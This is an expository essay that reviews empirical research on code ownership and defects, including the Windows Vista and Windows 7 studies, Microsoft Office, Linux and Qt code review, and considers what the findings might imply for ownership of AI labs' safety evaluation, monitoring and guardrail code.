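# Does Concentrated Ownership of Safety-Critical Components Reduce Failures in AI Development?

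## What ownership means and how it is measured

Code ownership means that particular people are responsible for particular parts of a program. A large program has thousands of components (files, libraries, drivers), and over the years dozens of engineers may change any one of them. Some companies want each component to have one clear owner. Others let any engineer change any part and hold the whole team responsible, which is called collective ownership. Researchers have used teams' change histories to compare defects in components that have a clear owner with defects in components that many people each edit a little. *Examining Ownership Models in Software Teams* (Koana, Le and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 79 papers from 2005 to 2022 and found 28 different definitions of ownership.

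The question also applies to AI labs, because much of what keeps a model from causing harm is software and the staff who run it, and labs have to decide who is responsible for that software. But nearly all the measurements come from products such as Windows and open-source programming tools, so any conclusion about a lab is an inference from them.

Labs run safety evaluations before or after release to test whether a model has dangerous abilities or behaves badly. A team writes tasks, such as requests for help with a cyberattack, gives them to the model and scores the results. A bug in the test harness, the code that feeds in tasks and collects answers, can cut answers short. The model then scores low, and the lab wrongly concludes that the model lacks an ability.

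Monitoring consists of the systems and staff that watch what a model does in testing or in use and respond to alerts. Software, often a second model, reads conversations or logs of actions and flags the suspicious ones. A person then decides whether to block an account, stop the model or dismiss the alert. Monitoring can fail even when the detector works, for example if an alert lands in a queue that two teams share and each assumes the other is reading it.

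Guardrail code consists of the filters, classifiers, system prompts and settings that limit what a deployed model will do. A classifier here is a smaller model that sorts requests or answers into allowed and forbidden, and a system prompt is standing instructions that the developer places before the user's messages. Small edits to this code can do large damage. For example, an engineer who wants faster responses might change one line in a settings file so that a new product bypasses the classifier.

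### Writing it, being named for it, controlling changes to it

An "owner" may be the person who wrote most of a component, the person the organization has formally named as responsible for it, or a person with the right to approve or block changes to it. Koana and colleagues distinguish authorship from ownership, which they define as responsibility for maintenance regardless of who wrote the code, but they note that other researchers use the words interchangeably. Researchers do this because change histories record who wrote the code, but the data often don't show who is responsible for it.

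GitHub, a website that hosts software projects, lets a project keep a file, CODEOWNERS, that lists the people or teams responsible for each part. *Automated Code Review Assignments* (Lulla, Kula and Treude, 2025) compared the individuals named in these files with each project's most frequent contributors. Of 10,287 named owners, 79% were outside their project's hundred most frequent contributors, and 137, about 1%, were the top contributor. A few projects with very long lists dominate these percentages, since the median project named one individual while the mean was sixteen. Counted by project, roughly one in five (137 of 645) named its most active contributor. The true share may be higher, because some projects name teams whose membership is not public. Even so, a researcher who identified owners by authorship alone would pick the wrong person in many projects.

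According to GitHub's *About code owners*, the site automatically asks listed owners to review changes to their files, but their approval is required only if an administrator turns on a separate setting. Even then, approval from one owner is enough, however many are listed. Lulla and colleagues examined the latest accepted change to an owned file in each of 162 projects and found that a named owner had reviewed, approved or merged it in about 40% of them. They did not separate projects that required an owner's approval from those that only requested a review.

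Other organizations combine these senses of ownership more closely. At Google, nearly every change needs a second engineer to confirm that the code is correct and understandable, and an owner of the directory to agree that it belongs there. An author who owns the directory needs only the second engineer's approval. *Code Reviews*, the policy of Chromium, the open-source project behind the Chrome browser, requires an owner to approve changes to each directory. Owners should have submitted a substantial number of changes there and have written or reviewed substantial work in the last ninety days. A Chromium owner is therefore usually an author and a gatekeeper as well as a named owner.

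A separate reviewer is someone who must approve a change but neither wrote it nor is responsible for shipping it. A directory owner may not qualify, since the owner may lead the team that wants to ship the change. In a lab, authorship, listed ownership and approval could all fall to different people. The engineer who wrote most of a filter may have moved to another project, a registry may list a manager as the filter's owner, and anyone on the product team may be able to approve edits to it.

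### The ownership share

Most of the measured evidence rests on authorship. The basic quantity is a person's ownership share of a component:

$$\text{ownership share} = \frac{\text{changes to the component by that person}}{\text{all changes to the component}}$$

A change usually means a commit, the set of edits that an engineer submits together. In *Don't Touch My Code!* (2011), Bird, Nagappan and colleagues used each person's share of a component's changes to study Windows Vista and Windows 7, and most later work follows them. They measured four things for each component: the highest share held by any one person, the number of major contributors (at least 5% of the changes), the number of minor contributors (less than 5%), and the total number of contributors. The highest share, or top share, is the component's ownership.

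Suppose a component received 100 changes during a release cycle. Ana made 62 of them, Ben 20, Chen 6, and four other people 3 each. The top share is 62%. Ana, Ben and Chen are major contributors, and the other four are minor.

Real components can be much messier. The table shows Ana's component beside three from Windows. The Windows figures come from Bacchelli's *Socio-technical Aspects in Software Systems*, lecture slides that reprint pages of the Windows study. One of the three, the library abocomp.dll, received 918 changes, 379 of them by its top contributor. The Microsoft researchers disguised the names of the other two components.

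| Component | Top share | Major contributors | Minor contributors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's component (invented) | 62% | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| abocomp.dll | 41% | 5 | 12 | 17 |
| A.dll | 49% | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| B.dll | 22% | 4 | 74 | 78 |

A.dll and B.dll have the same number of major contributors but different numbers of people who made a few changes each. The count of minor contributors is meant to measure that difference.

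The 5% threshold is a convention. *On the usefulness of ownership metrics in open-source software projects* (Foucault, Teyton and colleagues, 2015) reports that the Windows results held for thresholds between 2% and 10%. But *Code Ownership and Software Quality* (Greiler, Herzig and Czerwonka, 2015) uses a 50% threshold for single source files at Microsoft, because a file has far fewer contributors than a whole library. Under that threshold, Ana is the only major contributor to her component and the other six people are minor, so a count of minor contributors means little unless the threshold is given with it.

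Measured ownership depends on the size of the component. Greiler and colleagues point out that a library with weak ownership can contain hundreds of files, each with a single owner. If twenty engineers each write one file of a library and make equally many changes, the top contributor's share of changes is 100% for every file but 5% for the library. A lab that treated all its guardrail code as one component could conclude that nobody owned it, even if each filter had an obvious author.

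Ownership can also be measured by counting lines instead of changes. Ben may have written most of the component's text in his 20 changes while Ana made 62 small corrections. *Code Ownership* (Thongtanunam and Tantithamthavorn, 2024) applied two methods to 25 releases of seven open-source systems. One counted commits during the release cycle, and the other looked up who last modified each line still in the file. In the typical file, the two methods had between 0% and 40% of developers in common, depending on the system. In Windows, however, Bird and colleagues found that the number of changes and the number of lines a person contributed correlated above 0.9. The results are compatible because a line written years ago and never touched since counts under the line method but leaves no commit in the current cycle. Between 19% and 67% of the files in the open-source systems did not change during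 a cycle, so the commit method finds no owner for them. It would also find no contributors to a working safety filter that nobody has edited for a year.

The larger omission is code review. If Dana, one of the four people with 3 changes each, also reviewed 25 of the 100 changes, her ownership share would still be 3%, the same as that of the three others, who may have fixed a typo and left. Yet she would have examined more changes than Ben wrote, and she may be the person most likely to notice a mistake in a new one. *Revisiting Code Ownership and its Relationship with Software Quality* (Thongtanunam, McIntosh and colleagues, 2016) adds a second share that credits people for reviewing. With both shares, Dana would be classed as a minor author and a major reviewer. In six releases of Qt and OpenStack, two large open-source systems, between 13% and 58% of the developers classed as minor contributors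 by authorship were major contributors once reviews were counted.

The top contributor's share of changes also does not distinguish collective ownership from non-ownership, where many people change a component and nobody answers for its quality. Both produce a low top share and a long list of contributors. To tell them apart, a researcher would have to ask the team who gets called when the component breaks. Researchers use a separate measure, the truck factor, to estimate how badly a project would suffer if its main contributors left. It is the smallest number of departures that would put the project in serious trouble.

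### Counting defects

Researchers usually measure defects indirectly, by counting reports and repairs, and how they count varies between studies. Developers and testers find pre-release defects before a version ships. Post-release defects turn up afterwards, and customers may be the first to find them. For Windows, according to the pages Bacchelli reprints, the Microsoft researchers collected the failures recorded before release and in the first six months after it, traced each to the compiled file that caused it, and kept those the developers thought important enough to fix.

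Greiler and colleagues measured defects by counting bug fixes. Microsoft's engineers put a bug's identifier in the message that accompanies a change, and a data-mining tool matches it to the bug report and assigns the bug to every file in that change. The researchers excluded bug fixes when they computed ownership shares, because otherwise a buggy component would gain contributors as people repaired it. The results were very similar when they included the fixes.

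Foucault and colleagues distrust automatic matching of code changes to bug reports because developers often forget to cite the bug, and many entries labeled "bug" in tracking systems are really feature requests. One of the best automatic classifiers they considered had a precision of 0.53, so nearly half of the changes it flagged as bug fixes were something else. They therefore read the changes in seven open-source projects by hand. To make this manageable, they looked only at maintenance branches, which are copies of the code that receive repairs after a release and usually no new features. They ignored speed improvements and counted a repair that touched two modules once for each module.

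Thongtanunam and Tantithamthavorn note that a six-month window includes some resolved reports unrelated to the release under study and misses some of the release's defects because developers resolve them after the window closes. They instead used data that linked each bug to the releases it affected.

All these counts depend on somebody noticing the defect. Users complain when a program crashes, but hardly anyone outside the evaluation team can notice that a harness has been cutting off a model's answers. When a model scores low on a dangerous ability, the lab also has little reason to look for a defect. A lab that adopted these methods would probably undercount the failures it most needs to find, and a neglected evaluation could have fewer recorded defects than a well-maintained one.

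### Reading a Spearman correlation

With a number for ownership and a number for defects, researchers usually begin with Spearman's rank correlation. It measures how closely two orderings agree. Take five components with 0, 2, 4, 9 and 74 minor contributors and, in the same order, 1, 3, 2, 6 and 8 bug fixes. Replace each figure by its rank, which gives 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 for contributors and 1, 3, 2, 4, 5 for fixes. Two components are each one place out. When no values tie, the coefficient for *n* components whose ranks differ by *d* is

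$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)} = 1 - \frac{6 \times 2}{5 \times 24} = 0.9$$

A value of 1 means that the two rankings match perfectly, −1 means that one is the reverse of the other, and a value near 0 means that knowing a component's place in one ranking helps little in guessing its place in the other. Because the coefficient uses only ranks, it would still be 0.9 if the component with 74 minor contributors had 10 instead. This suits software data, in which most files have no bugs and a few have many, but it also means that the coefficient doesn't measure how many extra bugs an extra contributor brings.

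In the Windows Vista table that Bacchelli reprints, the number of minor contributors to a component has a rank correlation of 0.86 with pre-release failures, and the top contributor's share has one of −0.49. Components with more minor contributors tended strongly to have more failures, and components where the top contributor had a larger share tended, less strongly, to have fewer. Component size has a correlation of 0.75 with failures. Large components attract more people and contain more bugs, so some of the 0.86 may come from size, but a rank correlation between two quantities can't be used to determine how much.

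## The case for concentrated ownership

An engineer who makes most of the changes to a component learns things nobody writes down, such as why an odd-looking check is there and what broke the last time somebody removed it. An engineer who edits the component twice a year knows little of this and is more likely to make a mistake. People who favor concentrated ownership base their case on this difference. Greiler and colleagues cite earlier research that developers work hard to build mental models of code but rarely record them, so a newcomer can't catch up just by reading.

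The main contributor is also the person most likely to look after the component. Greiler and colleagues expect this "human quality guard" to review other people's changes and write tests. Code without a guard may have nobody who feels obliged to maintain it. An owner also gives other developers someone to ask. Bird and colleagues suspected, partly from talking to project managers, that developers misunderstand each other more often and build incompatible interfaces when many of them contribute to a component and none is the clear contact.

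Coordination gets harder as the number of contributors grows. Nagappan, Murphy and Basili, in *The Influence of Organizational Structure on Software Quality* (2008), take a formula for this from Fred Brooks, whose book *The Mythical Man-Month* is a classic on managing programmers. If *N* engineers work on a piece of code, the number of pairs who may need to talk to each other is

$$\frac{N(N-1)}{2}$$

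The Windows library A.dll has 8 contributors, who form 28 pairs that may need to communicate, while B.dll has 78 contributors and 3,003 pairs. If one engineer changes a function so that it returns milliseconds instead of seconds, any colleague who doesn't hear about it may write code that is wrong by a factor of a thousand. If the contributors to B.dll agree on changes with one owner among them, 77 lines of communication are enough.

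Supporters of concentrated ownership accept that an owner can become a bottleneck. Bird and colleagues presented their study as a way to find out whether the delay is worth it. Managers can't easily make an operating system smaller or simpler, but they can change the rules on who edits what. Strict rules make sense if ownership has a large effect on quality. Otherwise, a company can drop them and move engineers wherever it needs them.

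The argument extends to AI labs only by analogy. Suppose a safety filter blocks requests whose risk score passes a threshold. An engineer building a medical product finds that the filter rejects ordinary questions about drug doses, so she raises the threshold. She doesn't know that a filter for questions about poisons uses the same setting, so she weakens that filter too. The person who maintains the filters would probably have known this and could have given her product its own setting.

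### Windows Vista and Windows 7

More than 2,000 developers worked on Windows Vista and Windows 7, under Microsoft policies that favored strong ownership. Bird and colleagues studied the systems' thousands of binaries (executable files, shared libraries and drivers) because they could not reliably trace failures to particular source files. For each binary, they counted each developer's edits to its source files, excluding routine branch copies and merges.

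They had four hypotheses:

1. Components with many minor contributors have more failures.
2. Components whose top contributor has a high share of the changes have fewer failures.
3. The minor contributors to a component are major contributors to other components that it depends on or that depend on it.
4. Methods that predict defects from contribution records get much worse without the records of minor contributors.

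Bacchelli's lecture slides reprint the study's main results. This table gives the rank correlation of each measure with failures. Churn is the amount of code developers changed during the release cycle.

| Measure | Vista, before release | Vista, after release | Windows 7, before release | Windows 7, after release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total contributors | 0.84 | 0.70 | 0.92 | 0.24 |
| Minor contributors | 0.86 | 0.70 | 0.93 | 0.25 |
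| Major contributors | 0.26 | 0.29 | −0.40 | −0.14 |
| Top share | −0.49 | −0.49 | −0.29 | −0.02 |
| Component size | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.26 |
| Code churn | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.26 |
| Code complexity | 0.70 | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.37 |

Except for failures in Windows 7 after release, the number of minor contributors correlated more strongly with failures than any other measure that Microsoft collected. The exception arose because users had not yet reported any failures for many Windows 7 binaries at the time of the analysis. In every column, the top share has the sign that the second hypothesis predicts but is weaker than the count of minor contributors, and the −0.02 is not statistically significant.

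The total number of contributors correlates with failures almost as strongly as the number of minor contributors does. The two numbers are nearly equal in components with many contributors, such as B.dll, where 74 of 78 contributors were minor. The correlations therefore can't separate the effect of having many contributors from the effect of having many who each do little.

Size is a further complication. B.dll had eight times as many failures as A.dll before release and twice as many afterwards, which fits the theory, but it was also a larger library and had far more churn. To deal with this, Bird and colleagues used multiple linear regression, which estimates how much each measure adds when the others are held fixed. In outline, they fitted

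$$\log(\text{failures}) = b_0 + b_1\,\text{size} + b_2\,\text{churn} + b_3\,\text{complexity} + b_4\,\text{minor} + \dots$$

They used the logarithm because a few binaries had very many failures and would otherwise have dominated the result. For Vista's failures after release, the plain number worked well enough. They then asked how much of the variation in failures between binaries each version of the equation explained. The usual statistic for this, $R^2$, runs from 0 to 1, but it can never fall when a researcher adds another measure, even a useless one. They therefore used the adjusted version, which charges a penalty for each of the *p* measures in an equation fitted to *n* binaries:

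$$R^2_{\text{adj}} = 1 - (1 - R^2)\,\frac{n-1}{n-p-1}$$

The table shows the percentage of variation explained.

| Measures in the equation | Vista, before release | Vista, after release | Windows 7, before release | Windows 7, after release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size, churn and complexity only | 26% | 29% | 24% | 18% |
| These plus total contributors | 40% | 35% | 68% | 21% |
| These plus minor contributors | 46% | 41% | 70% | 21% |
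| These plus minor and major contributors | 48% | 43% | 71% | 22% |
| These plus minor and major contributors and top share | 50% | 44% | 72% | 22% |

The paper is inconsistent about two of these figures. Its text gives 28% instead of 18% for the basic equation in the last column, but 18% fits the gains printed beside the later rows. It also prints a gain of 35 points for total contributors in Windows 7 before release, but the percentages imply 44.

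Neither slip changes the main result. In Vista before release, size, churn and complexity left 74% of the variation in failures unexplained, and the number of minor contributors explained 20 of those 74 percentage points. In Windows 7, it explained 46 of 76. So component size and activity, at least as these three measures capture them, don't fully explain the association between minor contributors and failures.

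The top contributor's share, the closest measure of single ownership, added at most two points once the counts of minor and major contributors were included. The order in which the researchers added the measures made little difference, and the count of minor contributors still had the larger effect when added last. These results fit the study's title, *Don't Touch My Code!*, better than they fit the idea of a dominant owner. Binaries with few occasional contributors had fewer failures, and also knowing whether the top contributor had made 40% or 70% of the changes did little to improve predictions. Counting all contributors did nearly as well as counting only minor ones, especially in Windows 7 (68% against 70%).

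The equations explained failures after release less well than failures before it. Bird and colleagues suggest that Microsoft's testing and quality controls may have made up for weak ownership. If so, weak ownership would do more harm in software that gets less testing. If an AI lab tests its filters heavily but lets engineers edit its evaluation harness with few checks, weak ownership might have little effect on the filters and a large effect on the harness.

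Most minor contributors were probably not careless. Bird and colleagues had noticed, at Microsoft and in open-source projects such as Python and Postgres, that the owner of one component often has to change another that it relies on. In their example, a developer fixing media playback in Internet Explorer finds that she has to change the media playback library, which someone else owns. She may be an expert on the browser but new to the library. If a rule kept her out of the library, playback would stay broken unless the library's owner made the change for her. The engineer who raised the filter's threshold was in the same position.

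To test the fourth hypothesis, Bird and colleagues repeated earlier work that used records of who had contributed to each component to predict which components would fail. They compared predictions based on all changes with predictions based only on major contributors' changes and only on minor contributors' changes. The predictions were dramatically worse without the minor contributors. This is further evidence that minor contributions help predict where failures will occur, though it doesn't prove that those contributions contained the mistakes. Bird and colleagues make recommendations about policies for changing source code and about the use of resources such as code inspections. Based on their results, a company with only a few inspectors would do well to assign them to the components with the most minor contributors.

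A companion report suggests that the effect depends on how a project works. Gall, Devanbu and colleagues (2010), in *An Analysis of the Effect of Code Ownership on Software Quality*, compared Vista with two open-source projects, the Eclipse programming tool and the Firefox browser. Ownership was related to failures in all three, most strongly in Vista and least in Firefox. They concluded that the more a project follows an open-source style, the more team size matters and the less ownership levels do. Foucault and colleagues later found no strong relationship between ownership and failures in many of the open-source projects they examined.

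An AI lab resembles Microsoft in that its managers can assign work. But if its engineers can edit nearly any file, as in some research groups, the Firefox result may be the better guide. If so, the team would gain more from limiting how many people edit its guardrail code than from raising any one person's share of the edits.

### Files and directories in four Microsoft products

A manager can't do much about weak ownership of a whole library, because splitting it so that each piece has one owner would mean redesigning the system. Greiler and colleagues therefore studied individual source files and directories in six releases of Office, Office365, Exchange and Windows. Each release had several million lines of code and several hundred thousand changes.

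The table gives rank correlations with the number of bug fixes. A minor contributor here is anyone who made less than 50% of the changes, and bug fixes do not count toward ownership.

| Release | Top share, file | Minor contributors, file | Top share, directory | Percentage of contributors who are minor, directory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office 15 | −0.30 | 0.34 | −0.50 | 0.55 |
| Office 16 | −0.26 | 0.26 | −0.54 | 0.58 |
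| Exchange 2013 | −0.37 | 0.41 | −0.53 | 0.56 |
| Exchange 2015 | −0.32 | 0.33 | −0.48 | 0.51 |
| Office365 | −0.48 | 0.50 | −0.65 | 0.69 |
| Windows | −0.25 | 0.34 | −0.42 | 0.55 |

The pattern that Bird and colleagues found appears in every release, moderately for files and more strongly for directories. Most files have no bug fixes, so the number of fixes varies little between files, which limits the correlation at that level. Greiler and colleagues got broadly similar results when they excluded files that had changed only once, since those files necessarily have one author.

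The researchers then tested whether ownership alone could identify buggy code. They trained a random forest, a program that combines the predictions of many decision trees, on two thirds of the files or directories and tested it on the rest. For directories, a median of 76% of those it flagged had a bug, and it found a median of 60% of the buggy ones. For files, the medians were 74% and 38%. Much of the buggy code therefore had ownership figures that looked healthy.

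Frequently edited code has more chances to go wrong and tends to have more contributors. To check that ownership was not just a proxy for how often code was edited, Greiler and colleagues trained the same kind of model on the number of edits alone. It did far worse. Only 19% of the items it flagged had a bug, and it found between 3% and 27% of the buggy items. But the 19% figure is the same for all six releases, for both files and directories. Separately trained models rarely agree that closely, so something about this baseline may have made it unusually weak. The regressions on Windows are a stricter test, because they measure what ownership adds beyond size, churn and complexity combined.

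Weakly owned files, in which every contributor made less than half of the changes, had on average six times as many bugs as files with a strong owner. The same caution applies here, because some of the sixfold difference must come from activity. A weakly owned file must have at least three contributors and three changes, while most files in these products had only one or two contributors, so the comparison is between busy files and mostly quiet ones.

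Weakly owned files were also rare and clustered. About 90% of directories contained none, and a few contained many. A lab could therefore apply the finding without reorganizing all of its code. It could list the files in its guardrail and evaluation code that have no main contributor and look at the few directories where they cluster.

### What Office engineers thought of weak ownership

The Office team discouraged strong ownership and encouraged people to move around the organization, but almost three quarters of Office files still had a single contributor in a given release. Greiler and colleagues worked with the team for ten months and interviewed six people who knew the code to learn why the remaining files lacked an owner.

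The engineers had often expected particular files to be weakly owned because one team was handing the code to another, a different team was restructuring it, people were fixing bugs, or the design forced several teams to edit the same file. These cases didn't worry them. An expert in the area always heard about the changes and approved them, for example through code review. The engineers did worry about files they had not expected several people to edit, and they wanted to investigate those.

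This complicates the case for concentrated ownership. The Office engineers accepted many authors as long as somebody who knew the code approved each change, so the reviewer and the main author could be different people. Later researchers counted reviewing as a form of ownership for this reason. But nobody compared bug counts between the expected and the unexpected cases, so the engineers' lack of concern is only an informed opinion about their own code.

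It may be possible to use records to distinguish files that a group owns collectively from files that nobody owns. Greiler and colleagues found that the collectively owned files had contributors from significantly more of Microsoft's divisions, though they thought the measure needed more work. The result is surprising, since one might expect a file that several divisions edit to be neglected.

*Don't Touch My Code!* makes milder recommendations than its title suggests. It warns teams against enforcing strong ownership before they understand its effects, because strong ownership stops knowledge from spreading. It advises teams to investigate weakly owned files and to name an owner wherever accountability is unclear. The owner should know about every change to the file but need not be the only person allowed to edit it. Where a team can't or doesn't want to have an owner, the paper recommends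 more careful review and more testing.

The equivalent for guardrail code would be a list of every file that more than one team edits, with a note of whether the filter's maintainers expected the shared editing. An unexpected entry would be worth an hour of investigation even if the file had never caused a known failure.

### Security flaws and the number of developers

A gap in a safety filter is more like a security flaw, which lets an attacker in, than a bug in Office, which mostly annoys users. Andrew Meneely and Laurie Williams studied security flaws in the Linux operating system in *Secure Open Source Collaboration* (2009). According to a summary by Greiler and colleagues, files changed by more than nine developers were 16 times as likely to contain such a flaw.

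Like the sixfold difference at Microsoft, the Linux ratio probably reflects more than ownership. A file that ten people have changed is likely to be long and central to the system, and security researchers and attackers have more reason to search it for flaws. Greiler and colleagues also cite a 2008 study by Weyuker, Ostrand and Bell, which found that adding the number of developers who had ever worked on a file improved fault predictions only moderately. The Linux figure is therefore more useful for identifying risky files than for estimating what a team would gain by cutting the number of contributors. A lab could reasonably have its best testers start with a filter that ten people have edited, regardless of why so many people edited it.

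### When a team is the owner

Companies concentrate responsibility in teams as well as in individuals. Nagappan and colleagues studied this in Windows Vista, using eight measures of how a company's structure relates to a binary. They quote the computer scientist David Parnas, who called a software module "a responsibility assignment rather than a subprogram".

One of Nagappan and colleagues' measures, the depth of master ownership, finds the lowest level in a company's hierarchy that accounts for most of the edits to a piece of code. In their hypothetical company of 100 people, engineers made 250 edits to a library, and 190 of them (76%) came from a manager called ABCA and the seven engineers who report to her. That is above the 75% threshold the researchers took from earlier Windows data, so she counts as the library's owner, two levels below the division heads. If the edits had come from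 all over her division, the owner would have been the division head, who probably wouldn't know the library in detail and would be badly placed to judge a risky fix. The researchers expect deeper ownership to work better because decisions stay with people who know the code.

Their other measures include how many engineers have edited a binary, how many of them have since left the company, the number of edits, and the percentage of edits that come from the organization that owns the binary. Together, the eight measures identified failure-prone binaries better than churn, complexity, test coverage, dependencies between components or bugs found before release. This comparison doesn't show how much the depth of ownership contributed by itself. Some of the improvement may come from the head count that did so well in the later Windows study.

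When Greiler and colleagues counted how many managers at a given level had people editing a file or directory, the correlations with bug fixes were well below those for individual ownership, ranging from −0.10 to 0.31 for files and from −0.02 to 0.40 for directories. This measure is cruder, though, because it counts the teams involved but ignores how they divided the work, so a team that made 95% of the edits counts the same as a team that fixed one typo.

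The difference affects how a lab should read its own records. Suppose six engineers on one team make nearly all the changes to the monitoring system, in roughly equal numbers. Each has an ownership share of about 17%, so the system has no strong owner by that measure. Under the measure Nagappan and colleagues used, the manager the six report to is a clear owner. If the engineers came from six different teams, their individual shares would be the same, but the lowest manager responsible for three quarters of the edits could be a vice president who has never read the code.

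Thongtanunam and Tantithamthavorn found that, in 25 open-source releases, ownership based on recent commits was more strongly associated with defects than ownership based on who last modified each line. This is consistent with the case for concentrated ownership, since knowledge fades and an engineer who wrote a filter two years ago may no longer know it well enough to protect it. However, commit-based ownership also reflects how much a file has changed recently, and recent changes are themselves a source of bugs.

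## The case for shared ownership and many reviewers

The person who knows a component best is likely to overlook the same things in it every time. Advocates of shared ownership therefore argue that involving more people will uncover more defects, spread knowledge of the code through the team, and keep one person's blind spots from determining what ships. Some mainly want many people to review the code, while others want many people to change it, which is riskier.

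### Linus's law

In the early 1990s, Linus Torvalds released new versions of the Linux operating system very often, sometimes more than once a day, to volunteers who tested them and sent back fixes. Most programmers then believed that a small group had to scrutinize a large program for a long time before anyone else saw it. The programmer Eric Raymond drew a rule from Torvalds's success and named it Linus's law: "Given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow." His chapter *Release Early, Release Often*, in *The Cathedral and the Bazaar*, gives a more careful version, which is that with enough testers and co-developers, somebody will quickly pin down almost any problem and the fix will be obvious to somebody. Torvalds pointed out that these are often different people, and that finding the problem is harder than fixing it.

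Raymond's explanation depends on variety among users. Each runs the program differently and brings different tools and habits of thought, so a bug that baffles the program's author may be easy for another user. Volunteers also select themselves. Someone who submits a fix has cared enough to use the program, learn how it works and produce something that seems to solve the problem.

Raymond argues that Brooks's formula for the number of pairs who may need to talk doesn't apply to testers. A hundred developers who must all coordinate form 4,950 pairs, but a hundred testers who each report to one coordinating developer need only a hundred lines of communication. Linus's law is therefore compatible with having an owner, as in Linux, where thousands of people looked for bugs and Torvalds decided what went into the code.

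Raymond's evidence is that Linux worked. He argues that if Linus's law were false, a system edited by so many people should have collapsed under its undiscovered bugs. One success with nothing to compare it to is weak evidence, and the Linux files that many developers had changed were the most likely to contain security flaws. But that result is based on how many people edited a file, and Raymond's argument is mostly about testers.

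The law applies poorly to some of the software in an AI lab. Thousands of outsiders can probe a deployed safety filter, and they do find gaps. But an evaluation harness has no outside users, so only people at the lab can find its bugs. Raymond also accepts that some bugs will reach users, because the next release comes soon and cautious users can stay on a stable version. But a lab that has published a dangerous model's weights can't take them back with a new release.

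### Collective ownership and code that nobody owns

Extreme programming, a method for small teams that work in short cycles, includes a rule of collective ownership. As *Collective Code Ownership* states it, any developer may change any line to add a feature, fix a bug or improve the design, so nobody becomes a bottleneck. The rule's defenders add that a chief architect often gives wrong answers, since no one can hold a large system in their head while other programmers keep changing it. Shore and Warden (2021), in *Collective Code Ownership*, a chapter of their book on agile development, write, "We are all responsible for all our code."

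That duty separates collective ownership from non-ownership, where nobody is responsible for the code. Martin Nordberg drew this distinction in *Managing Code Ownership*, a 2003 article that describes four models, from one person owning a whole system to a team owning everything together. He thought no model was best for every project and that many projects should change models as they go.

A team can slide from collective ownership into non-ownership without deciding to. Appelo (2008), in *Code Ownership Revisited*, builds on Nordberg and compares the slide to the tragedy of the commons, in which each user gains from a shared resource while its upkeep falls on everyone. A developer gets credit for a feature as soon as she ships it, but the muddled interface she leaves behind slows the whole team later. Appelo thinks that only strong discipline prevents this. Extreme programming supplies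 that discipline through practices such as working in pairs at one screen, writing automated tests, meeting daily and merging everyone's work continuously. A team that adopts collective ownership without these practices lacks the discipline that makes it safe.

Appelo also criticizes individual ownership. An owner who refuses a change forces colleagues to write workarounds that can take more work than the change would have, and an owner with a monopoly may stop improving the code. AgileConnection's *Balancing Individual versus Collective Code Ownership* lists similar problems with exclusive control, including long waits and owners who protect their own module at the expense of the whole system. Neither article contains measurements. Appelo took most of his arguments from books and online articles, and the AgileConnection article relies on what its writers had seen in teams. Appelo also concedes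 that collective ownership takes time every day, because people who must be able to take over each other's work have to keep up with it. He compares this to paying an insurance premium against losing knowledge.

Shared guardrail code in a lab could appear to meet the standards of extreme programming even though nobody owns it. Suppose four product teams may all edit the settings file for a safety filter. They own it collectively if they write tests for it together and one of them always responds when it breaks. If each team tests only that its own product still works, nobody owns the file, even though all four teams use it.

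### Bugs in code that one person wrote

The Windows researchers counted contributors to whole components. In *Ownership, Experience and Defects*, Rahman and Devanbu (2011) instead used version history to identify who had contributed to the specific code that developers later had to repair. They found that code implicated in bugs was more strongly associated with a single developer's contribution, the opposite of what we would expect if having many authors caused bugs.

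Rahman and Devanbu also found that an author's experience with the particular file mattered more for avoiding mistakes than general experience. According to a short review by Aranda (2011), in *Ownership, Experience, and Defects*, general experience in the project did not correlate with the rate of defects. They suggest aiming quality control at changes that a single developer makes with little prior experience of the file.

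Advocates of shared ownership can fairly cite the first result, since it suggests that code needs a second person's attention. The second result supports the other side, because a single developer with little experience of a file is very often the kind of minor contributor who worried the Windows researchers. The two studies are consistent if a component with 78 contributors contains many short passages, each written by one minor contributor working alone. Such a component would have too many authors overall but too few for each passage.

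A company could stop developers from changing files they don't know well, or allow the changes and have someone who knows the file review them. Rahman and Devanbu's results don't show which remedy works better.

### Does reviewed code have fewer defects?

On most software teams, developers other than the author now review each code change and decide whether to merge it. *A Systematic Literature Review and Taxonomy of Modern Code Review* (Davila and Nunes, 2021) found 139 papers on the practice. Its rules are looser than those of the formal inspections of the 1970s, which required meetings and checklists. A reviewer today may approve a change after only glancing at it on a screen.

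In *The Impact of Code Review Coverage and Code Review Participation*, McIntosh, Kamei and colleagues (2014) tested whether such light review still helps. They studied two releases of Qt and one each of VTK, a graphics toolkit, and ITK, an image-analysis toolkit. They dropped Android and LibreOffice because they could link only 2% and 14% of those projects' changes to a review. For each component, they measured review coverage, the share of changes that somebody had reviewed. They used regression to relate coverage to defects fixed in the six months after release, controlling for size, complexity, churn, earlier defects and the ownership measures from the Windows study.

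Review coverage was significant in two of the four releases. In Qt 5.0.0, the model predicts at least one post-release defect in an otherwise typical component when reviewers have seen less than 60% of its changes, and at least two when they have seen less than 6%. In VTK, the threshold for one defect is 29%. These predictions are less precise than they look because the researchers rounded every positive fraction up, so a prediction of 0.1 defects counts as one.

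Their counts also allow a simpler comparison, which the next table makes. It gives the number of components with at least one post-release defect.

| Release | Defective, among components with full review | Defective, among all others |
|---|---|---|
| Qt 5.0.0 | 222 of 1,201 (18%) | 32 of 138 (23%) |
| Qt 5.1.0 | 131 of 1,175 (11%) | 56 of 162 (35%) |
| VTK 5.10.0 | 1 of 8 (13%) | 14 of 162 (9%) |
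| ITK 4.3.0 | 20 of 125 (16%) | 4 of 93 (4%) |

The evidence that review coverage alone reduces defects is weak. Fully reviewed components had clearly fewer defects only in Qt 5.1.0, and the regression found no significant effect for that release. In ITK, fully reviewed components did worse. However, only 8 of ITK's 352 changes lacked a review, so many of the 93 components that were not fully reviewed may not have changed at all, and unchanged code gets few new bugs.

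How people reviewed changes mattered more consistently. In components with full coverage, McIntosh and colleagues measured three kinds of lax review: changes that only their author approved, changes approved faster than 200 lines an hour, and changes that nobody discussed. Lack of discussion was significant in all three releases with enough data, while self-approval was significant only in Qt 5.0.0 and fast approval only in Qt 5.1.0. In Qt 5.0.0, the model predicts five additional defects in a component where authors alone approved at least 84% of the changes. In both Qt releases, it predicts at least two defects in a component where more than 71% of changes drew no discussion.

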